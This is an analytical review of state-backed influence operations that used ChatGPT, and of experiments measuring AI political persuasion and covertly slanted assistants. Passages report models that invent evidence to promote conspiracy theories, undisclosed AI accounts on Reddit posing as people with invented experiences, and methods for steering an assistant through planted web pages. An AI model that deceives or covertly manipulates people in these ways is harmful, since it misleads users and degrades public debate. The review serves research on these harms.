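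The operators of the second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, and one of them described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a platform with coordinated comments. The operators mostly asked for short English comments and political cartoons that attacked American tariffs and technology policy. They wanted the cartoons to show President Trump but never Xi Jinping. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, but OpenAI's models did not write those posts. OpenAI rated this activity Category One. It stayed on one platform, and most of the posts received little or no visible engagement.

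OpenAI has a stake in both cases, because one campaign attacked the company directly and the other attacked the data centres its business needs. It therefore has an interest in portraying criticism of data centres as foreign propaganda. However, it acknowledged that the operators were exploiting genuine public concerns, and its finding that they had failed makes the threat look smaller.

On the day the report came out, *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, used it to argue that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting American openness to divide people. It also quoted the finding that the campaigns had attracted no authentic engagement.

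In August, X found a much larger network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, according to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). It found that 200 of them were posting in ways that could manipulate the debate over American AI and energy policy. The headline is about data centres, but X singled out only 0.1% of the accounts for posting on the subject.

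### The International Burke Institute

A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed on 25 August put more effort into looking respectable. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-styled community of experts with a street address in Israel and a website registered in February 2025. The site claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably and reports that criticised France, Germany and the European Union.

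The operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and they told it to remove any clue that they spoke Russian. They did not use OpenAI's models for the site's articles. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet. One was a study of migration policy that the site attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

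A language model could have written 36 articles in minutes, but copying suited the operators better because they wanted the appearance of scholarship and could take real scholarship without paying for it. Some other pages appeared to be machine translations. One called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", leaving the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated.

The institute's social media posts typically had few views, and its official accounts had few subscribers. The operation's Telegram channels had more, about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the whole operation at the low end of Category Three. It considered the institute more significant for what its operators could have built on it later than for the audience it had reached. Follower counts are an uncertain measure of audience, since operators can buy followers and many real followers never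 read the channel.

### Dark Clark

The widest-reaching operation that OpenAI has reported used AI mostly for paperwork. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that worked through invented journalists and a front think tank. The Russian one, which the company calls "Dark Clark", targeted several Latin American countries, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and also interfered in the domestic politics of Argentina and Bolivia.

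According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

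The operators also controlled a front organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented manager called Mia Clark. It presented itself as a platform for research on relations between India and Latin America. Under Clark's name, the operators hired researchers in the region, who apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. The method is almost the same as that of PeaceData in 2020, and Russian operators were still paying people to write six years later, even though capable language models were available to anyone.

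The most successful hoax began in May 2026, when the operators, by their own account, posed as Lima's regional education authority and sent schools an email telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles hate him because his movement killed Polish civilians. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet then reported that one such event had taken place, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

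That response put Dark Clark in Category Five, the first time OpenAI had given a rating that high. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes another fake, a recording of an employee of Bolivia's state water company claiming that the authorities were about to cut off water to La Paz. It was released during anti-government protests, and the Bolivian government issued a denial.

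A denial is good evidence that officials had heard the rumour and took it seriously, but it is little evidence of how many people believed it. The Category Five rating similarly depends on one politician's reaction to one story. It shows that a fabrication can travel from a Peruvian school to the European Parliament, but it does not show that Polish or Peruvian opinion of Ukraine changed.

Much of the information about this operation also comes from its operators, who had a reason to exaggerate because they were reporting to their boss. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. Lautman gives two possible examples. The operators claimed responsibility for a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Other investigators had linked both to Politology, a successor to Yevgeny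 Prigozhin's influence network. Either the operators were lying or they belonged to that network, and OpenAI could not establish which.

### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", made more use of AI for writing. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors and polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 of their articles in roughly a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. NPR names the British site Middle East Monitor and the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without an editor's approval. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, though Antoniuk notes that one had nearly two million Facebook followers.

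AI probably made a real difference, although the operators still had to persuade editors one at a time. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the articles read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier.

They also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two:

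| Operation | What ChatGPT mainly did | Where the content appeared | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | Wrote comments, drew comics, edited images | Mainly X | No separate rating |
| Tech and Tariffs | Wrote comments and drew cartoons | X | One |
| International Burke Institute | Wrote posts promoting a website | Five social platforms | Low Three |
| Dark Clark | Wrote reports for a superior | Social media; Peruvian and Polish press | Five |
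| Bogus Bylines, articles | Polished articles and pitches | About a dozen online outlets | Four |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Wrote comments in bulk | Social media | Two |

The last two rows are a useful comparison because the same operators used the same model for both. Across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, OpenAI also finds that those that get content into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. The Breakout Scale partly guarantees this result, since it puts any operation that gets into the media in a higher category regardless of readership. Johnson reports that the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions. But readers of the Middle East Monitor have at least chosen to read the site, while a comment from an account with no followers may have no readers.

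These cases support Nimmo's point about distribution. Operators have had inexpensive, fluent text for years, and the successful ones found ways to reach audiences that others had built. A steered assistant would also give a campaign access to an existing audience, and a very large one. The comparison therefore depends on whether it is easier to get a claim past an editor or into ChatGPT's answers.

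### No reported attempt to steer an assistant

OpenAI's June and August reports describe no attempts to steer an assistant's answers, and neither do press accounts of its October report. All five operations used an assistant to write, translate, draw or plan. The known attempts to steer assistants from outside were discovered through investigations of websites and foreign-agent filings.

The operators' own documents make this absence more informative. The Data Center Bandwagon team's strategy report covered Facebook's groups, pages, advertising tools and recommendation system. The Dark Clark operators wrote at length to impress a superior, and even claimed credit for other people's graffiti. If they had thought they were changing what ChatGPT told Latin Americans about Ukraine, they would probably have mentioned it.

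OpenAI's investigators look for people who misuse ChatGPT accounts, but a campaign can steer ChatGPT from outside without an account. It can publish web pages written by hand or with another company's model and wait for ChatGPT to retrieve them. OpenAI would see evidence of this only if it examined the sources of ChatGPT's answers. It might also be slower to announce that someone had manipulated ChatGPT than that someone had used it to write comments that got little engagement.

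Some of the material might have influenced assistants. The Burke Institute's website, much like the Hanover Institute's, had country reports, a numerical index and academic-looking authors. The Iranian articles appeared on established news sites that assistants may well retrieve. OpenAI did not describe either operation as an attempt to reach chatbots, but an auditor could still ask several assistants about the subjects of those articles and see which pages the assistants cite.

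### What takedown reports leave out

A company sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI can read an operator's prompts but has to search other companies' platforms for the posts, while X can see only the posts. Operators can also move between AI providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connected the influence service that Anthropic had exposed to "A2Z", an operation that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier, so the two companies had seen different periods of the same actor's work.

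Operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers appear in these reports only if they also use a commercial service. This gap is probably largest for China. Hanhijärvi concludes that Chinese operators can already rely on strong domestic AI, whereas Russian ones depend on tools from the open market. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations", and the company later noted that this strategy emphasised Chinese open-weight models running locally. The two campaigns about American technology may therefore have been the work of the less careful teams.

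Takedown reports can describe only the operations that companies catch. Linvill told NPR that the Russian operators were caught partly because they used AI as a shortcut for their paperwork. A team that wrote its own memos might have avoided notice and might also have been better at propaganda, so the average reach of exposed operations may understate the average for all operations. It could also overstate it, because operations that reach large audiences attract more investigators.

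Companies also choose what to publish. A report of a failed foreign campaign makes a company look vigilant without suggesting that its product did much harm. Outside researchers could check such claims, but fewer in the United States can now do so. DiResta (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that the country has dismantled much of its infrastructure for countering disinformation, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. She has a personal stake because she helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that came under political attack.

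Even a complete record of posts and views would not show whether a campaign had worked. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can assess influence rigorously only by comparing people's behaviour with what it would probably have been without the campaign. Platform metrics are at best an intermediate step, because a post may get a million views without changing anyone's opinion, or reach only 50 people but have an editor or a minister among them.

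### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

Few researchers have come close to such a comparison outside a laboratory. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). They surveyed almost 1,500 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 presidential campaign and matched the answers with the posts in those users' feeds. This let them count how often each person could have seen a post from a Russian account and check whether the more exposed people changed their views differently.

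Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts. These heavily exposed users tended to be strong Republicans, who already favoured the candidate the Russian campaign supported. Most people also saw far more political material from American news media and politicians than from the Russian accounts. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, political polarisation or voting.

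The study gives a reason to expect propaganda in social media feeds to have little effect, whether a person or an AI writes it. Algorithms and circles of friends tend to deliver partisan messages to people who already agree. AI makes these messages cheaper to produce but does not change who follows whom.

The study is still observational, because nobody assigned people at random to see Russian posts. A sample of this size could miss a very small effect, which can matter in a close election. The researchers could count the posts in a person's feed but could not tell which ones the person read. They also had no data on Facebook or Instagram, where the Internet Research Agency was also active, or on the effects of the hacked Democratic emails that Russia released through other channels. Comparing individuals cannot reveal an effect that reached everyone at once, for example through months of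 news coverage about Russian interference.

### A propaganda site that adopted AI

The 2016 campaign predates language models that could write usable articles. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, adopted them. In September 2023, the site began using one of OpenAI's models to rewrite other outlets' articles with a political slant. The researchers could date the change because the site had carelessly published some of its instructions to the model along with the articles.

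After the change, the site published more than twice as many articles a day and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed American adults articles from before and after the change and found that the later ones were about as persuasive. The site achieved this with a model that is now several generations out of date.

This is stronger evidence about AI than most takedown reports provide, because it compares the same operation before and after it adopted AI. But it covers a single site, whose owners may have changed their staff or budget at the same time. The study also does not show that doubling the number of articles doubled the number of readers. Survey participants read the articles because researchers gave them the text, so the survey did not test whether the site could reach an audience. The extra articles may have helped DC Weekly mainly by surrounding its invented stories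 with ordinary-looking news, which made them more convincing.

### Changing the subject instead of people's minds

A later study examined invented stories about Volodymyr Zelensky, some of which had appeared on DC Weekly. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, two of the Clemson researchers who worked on the DC Weekly paper, describe the later study in a Tech Policy Press interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They criticise earlier researchers for mostly asking whether Russian propaganda had changed people's behaviour or votes, when the aim may have been to change what people talked about.

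The study followed 11 stories about Zelensky's supposed corruption that Storm-1516, the Russia-linked group behind the Talarico video, spread over a year and a half. According to the stories, he had bought a villa in Egypt and a Bugatti, and his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery in New York. The operators placed each story online, then used influencers to introduce it to communities that were likely to believe it, and relied on real users to repeat it. Researchers call this narrative laundering because the process hides the stories' Russian origin.

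The stories had a feature that made them easy to measure. Hardly anybody had used the word "Cartier" in a post about Zelensky before the operation did, and nobody could discuss the story without it. Linvill, Warren and their colleagues could therefore calculate a simple share:

share = posts on X containing both "Zelensky" and the story's keyword ÷ all posts on X containing "Zelensky"

Almost no posts about Ukraine's president were about the yacht story in the weeks before Russian operators launched it. In the week after launch, the 11 stories the operators made up each accounted for an average of about 8% of posts about him. Linvill says any marketing company would celebrate such a result.

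The figure counts posts by the operators and the influencers they used, as well as posts that mocked or debunked the story. The researchers read a large sample of the messages to check for oddities, but their definition of the conversation includes debunkings. They also chose well-documented stories, which are probably among the operation's more successful ones. The study does not isolate the role of AI, since laundering a story depends more on an attractive lie and willing influencers than on a language model.

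Propaganda may still succeed without persuading people. Linvill points out that policymakers may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. A government could then hesitate to send aid to Ukraine because a corruption story seemed popular, even if few voters believed it. The Peruvian hoax worked similarly, since its most prominent effect was a politician's statement. Other campaigns may aim only to make people distrust everything they read, which a survey about a particular candidate or war would be unlikely to detect.

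This defence of propaganda is hard to test. If persuading people, distracting them, impressing officials and spreading distrust all count as success, almost any outcome qualifies, and contractors have good reason to redefine their goals afterwards. The Clemson study avoids this problem by measuring one specified outcome. Nobody has yet shown with a similar measurement that the 8% changed a parliamentary vote or a decision about aid.

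A steered assistant is a poor substitute for propaganda if the aim is to change the public conversation. Users cannot see that thousands of others have received the same answer, and a politician cannot cite that answer as a sign of public anger. But propaganda can lead people to ask an assistant about a subject. The Clemson researchers followed the Zelensky stories from social media into Google searches, and some people who look up a rumour will now ask a chatbot instead.

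## Experiments on open persuasion by AI

The Clemson researchers measured what people talked about but not what they believed. Experiments can measure belief directly, and researchers have tested AI persuasion on more than 100,000 people. In nearly all of these experiments, the AI argues openly for one side, so the results are good evidence about generated propaganda but weaker evidence about steered assistants, which would have to appear neutral.

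### How the experiments work

Participants usually begin by rating how far they agree with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns them at random to groups. One group reads a persuasive text or chats with a model that the researchers have told to argue for a position. The control group reads nothing on the subject, or chats about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers calculate:

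effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Because chance decides who goes where, the groups should be alike in everything except the persuasion.

An effect of 10 percentage points (pp) on this scale means that the average rating was 10 points higher, not that one person in ten changed sides. Some researchers instead measure the share of people who agree with the statement, which can rise sharply if many people move slightly, from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree". Effects on these two measures are not directly comparable.

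### Written propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They collected six articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write three articles on the subject of each. They gave the model a sentence or two stating the original article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate.

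| What participants read | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each subject, from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

Two of the 18 unselected articles did not make the intended point. Without them, the difference between GPT-3's articles and the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant.

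These effects of around 20 percentage points are larger than most later ones, partly because the researchers measured the share of people who agreed, and partly because the subjects were obscure. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, and few readers are likely to have had a firm opinion about that beforehand.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it established early on that the quality of the writing would not hold propagandists back.

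### What conversation adds

A chatbot can answer a reader's objections, which a posted article cannot do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the difference this makes in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that argued for a set position.

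Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 pp on a 0–100 scale, and one by GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9 pp. Conversations with the same models, which lasted nine minutes on average, moved opinion 2.9 and 3.6 pp more than the messages did. A text that takes about a minute to read therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The advantage of conversation is not certain, because *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

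A campaign can also get the benefit of conversation without steering ChatGPT, by building its own chatbot or having a model reply to people from fake accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a campaign could make such a model persuasive cheaply. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change a participant's mind most, and sent the participant that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 percentage points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

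Post-training affected persuasiveness more than the scale of pre-training did. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 percentage points apart in persuasive effect, while a tenfold increase in pre-training compute predicted a gain of only 1.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added 0.4 points on average.

Personalisation had only a weak effect, which removes one apparent advantage of steering a popular assistant that may know a great deal about its users. However, the researchers gave their models only a participant's initial opinion, the reasons for it and a few facts such as age and political party. Personalisation might work better for an assistant with years of a user's conversations.

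### Elections and campaign advertisements

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the American experiment randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters more than two points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points. The American shifts were probably smaller because voters had already heard so much about both candidates.

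The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. In the United States, 3.1 pp more participants chose Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the equivalent difference was 8.4 pp for Mark Carney and 9.8 pp for Pierre Poilievre. These figures compare chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so they overstate the effect of either chatbot alone. Participants who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot became 2.1 pp more likely to say they would vote for her.

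*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with video messages, which campaigns already use to persuade people. Its two experiments had 19,145 American participants. In the first, some people watched a 30-to-60-second video in which an advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, while others discussed the proposal with a chatbot. The video raised support for the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points.

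On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for a video. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault blanked out the video, so the researchers adapted a figure from an earlier experiment.

The chatbots, however, took much more of each person's time. In a typical conversation, the participant had to read and reply to 614 words from the model over seven turns. The video may well have achieved more per minute of attention, which campaigns usually have to pay for.

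Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments and Grok was the least, though it still outperformed the videos. Grok is also the assistant whose owner has most visibly interfered with its answers.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement on a 0–100 scale, and the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

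| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

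An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero.

The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

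### Many claims, delivered quickly

A slowed AI loses its lead, probably because it can no longer make as many factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is consistent with the 2025 experiments, in which telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best of eight prompting strategies, with an effect of 10.6 pp against 8.3 pp for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well.

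Nobody knows why messages with more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little persuasive effect, a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

Other results complicate this explanation. Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts, and in Canada this cut the gain in votes for Poilievre from 7.2 pp to 2.5 pp. But it made no significant difference to the vote for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Chen and colleagues reused the fact-heavy prompt from the 2025 experiments and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 pp to 11.0 pp. In their conversations, citing sources and numbers was not significantly associated with opinion change. Urging people to act, for example by signing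 a petition, had the strongest association. This is only a correlation, and models may call for action more often when someone already seems to agree.

The slowed AI made two-thirds fewer claims but kept about 70% of its effect, which is also evidence against relying too heavily on the number of claims.

Prompting a model to make many factual claims makes it less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, the fact-heavy prompt cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% in the more persuasive version of GPT-4o. A model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of good evidence. The false claims don't seem to have helped persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

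Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants felt their partner had lied. David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 experiments and the election study, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can also mislead by leaving things out.

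### Conspiracy theories and the effect of accuracy

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model can correct a false belief more easily than it can create one, as it should if the truth has a natural advantage in these conversations. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. The study had no control group because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in belief after a chat on an unrelated topic.

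Belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points when standard GPT-4o promoted it and fell by 12.9 points when the model argued against it. A version without OpenAI's safeguards was about as persuasive. Participants also thought the model promoting the theory gave stronger arguments and was more collaborative.

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its promotion of conspiracy theories became less effective, raising belief by only 4.6 points, while its debunking worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it kept 64% of the effect it had without the instruction by selecting true but suggestive details and omitting their context.

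The researchers repeated the test with newer models, which they allowed to invent evidence:

| Model told to promote a conspiracy theory | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. A developer can therefore build a model that resists this kind of order, but a developer that wanted to steer its own assistant would have no reason to build in that resistance. Such a model would work poorly for an outside campaign's propaganda, but the campaign could easily choose another.

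After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. Even the models that successfully promoted the theories made people at most slightly more willing to post in support of them. A campaign that depends on real users to repeat its stories, as Storm-1516 does, would therefore gain little from private conversations of this kind.

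### What a hidden slant gives up

A covertly steered assistant cannot make full use of most of these methods. Someone who asks about a treaty wants an explanation, and an answer that listed 37 reasons to oppose it would look like advocacy. The assistant has to present the other side, include some caveats and avoid telling the user to sign a petition. In Chen and colleagues' conversations, acknowledging uncertainty and trade-offs was associated with smaller changes of opinion. False claims are also risky, because users and auditors can check them.

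The 2025 experiments allow a rough estimate of part of the loss. Each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 pp, so an answer with five slanted claims instead of 25 would be about 6 pp less persuasive. But the slowed AI was only 4.2 pp less persuasive when its claims fell from 37 to 12, so brevity may reduce persuasion by less than this estimate. The effect of appearing neutral is harder to estimate, because the models in these experiments did not have to appear neutral.

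On the other hand, a hidden slant does not put people on their guard. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before a persuasive chat gave participants some protection. Users of a covertly steered assistant would get no such warning.

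Costello and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether an assistant's regular users would be easy to influence. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more readily, in either direction, but frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, perhaps because they had learned from experience that chatbots make mistakes.

### How long the effects last

Most researchers measure opinion within minutes, but an election may be weeks or months away. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, reports that about a third of the American election effect remained several weeks later.

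The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, a level too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous after about four and a half months.

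A campaign that wants votes should therefore try to persuade people shortly before they vote. Posts, advertisements and changes to a system prompt can easily be timed this way, but text planted for pre-training cannot take effect until a new model is released. Weekly conversations with an assistant could in principle renew a fading effect, but these experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

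### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to dispute them. The forum's users had not consented to the experiment. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model picked the best, and the system posted it after a random delay. In some cases, the models first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their old posts.

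The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had finished. The moderators made it public on 26 April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers withdrew their draft paper, and the moderators released the comments.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify 1,532 of these comments from 33 accounts. The accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history, in 43% of the comments, and appealed to personal experience that the AI could not have had in 65%. Three-quarters of the comments cited outside sources such as laws or research. Earlier studies of the same forum had found that most human replies make no claim to authority. The comments show how a model behaves when it is used only to win arguments. The episode also shows that such accounts can post for four months on a closely moderated forum.

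The archived comments are poor evidence of whether the arguments worked. The archive does not identify which model or method produced each comment, so researchers cannot use it to compare personalised replies with generic ones. It also has no control group. The only measure of success Jaidka and Ahmed give is the publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 "deltas" per account, which users award to a comment that has changed their view. People on this forum have asked to hear opposing arguments, and they award deltas partly out of courtesy. Some of the users may also have been bots.

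The 1,532 comments appeared in 1,515 threads, so the accounts mostly left a single comment per thread. In this respect the experiment resembles written propaganda more than the long conversations that researchers have tested in surveys.

### Paid participants

Apart from those on Reddit, participants in these experiments had agreed to be studied, usually for money. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour to talk to the debaters and the AI, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that such long exchanges would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that people who would never volunteer might respond differently. The same problem affects tests of written propaganda, but it is worse for conversation, which takes more time and effort.

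Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and still collect their full fee, but on average they stayed for seven. People who have started arguing about politics with a chatbot may therefore be willing to continue, but the experiments don't show how many would start without being paid.

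## Experiments on covertly steered assistants

Far fewer people have taken part in experiments in which the AI's aim was hidden. In short experiments, slanted tools have changed opinions and choices considerably, often without most users noticing. In the one long experiment, where people used a chatbot for their own purposes for eight weeks, the hidden slant had almost no effect.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A steered assistant does some of each, because users can read its reasons but don't know that someone chose them for a political purpose.

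### Search rankings and writing tools

Researchers were testing hidden bias in other tools before chatbots became popular. *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, describes five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine that ranked pages favouring one candidate above pages favouring the other. The biased order could increase the number of people who supported the favoured candidate by 20% or more, for example from 50 supporters to 60 in a group of 100. The researchers could also disguise the bias, such as by placing one opposing page near the top, so that participants showed no awareness of it.

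Many of the American participants were choosing between candidates for prime minister of Australia, about whom they knew very little. The task also required them to read about the election.

A writing assistant is closer to a steered chatbot, since people use it to get something done, not to hear an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a model that favoured one side. The participants' own opinions moved towards the model's. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most did not notice the AI's bias. Jakesch and colleagues called the shift "likely transient" when discussing the ethics of the experiment, but they had not yet studied how long it lasted.

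*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two follow-up experiments by some of the same researchers, in which a total of 2,582 people wrote short essays. Dolan (2026) describes the method in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, participants wrote about standardised tests in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured testing. They could accept a phrase by pressing the tab key. On a scale from 1 to 5, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than those of people who wrote without help, equivalent to about 12 points on a 0–100 scale.

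A third group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, which had less effect than the suggestions. The new information therefore doesn't fully explain the shift. People may have come to believe what they had just written, although about 30% of those with the writing tool accepted none of its suggestions and still moved towards its position.

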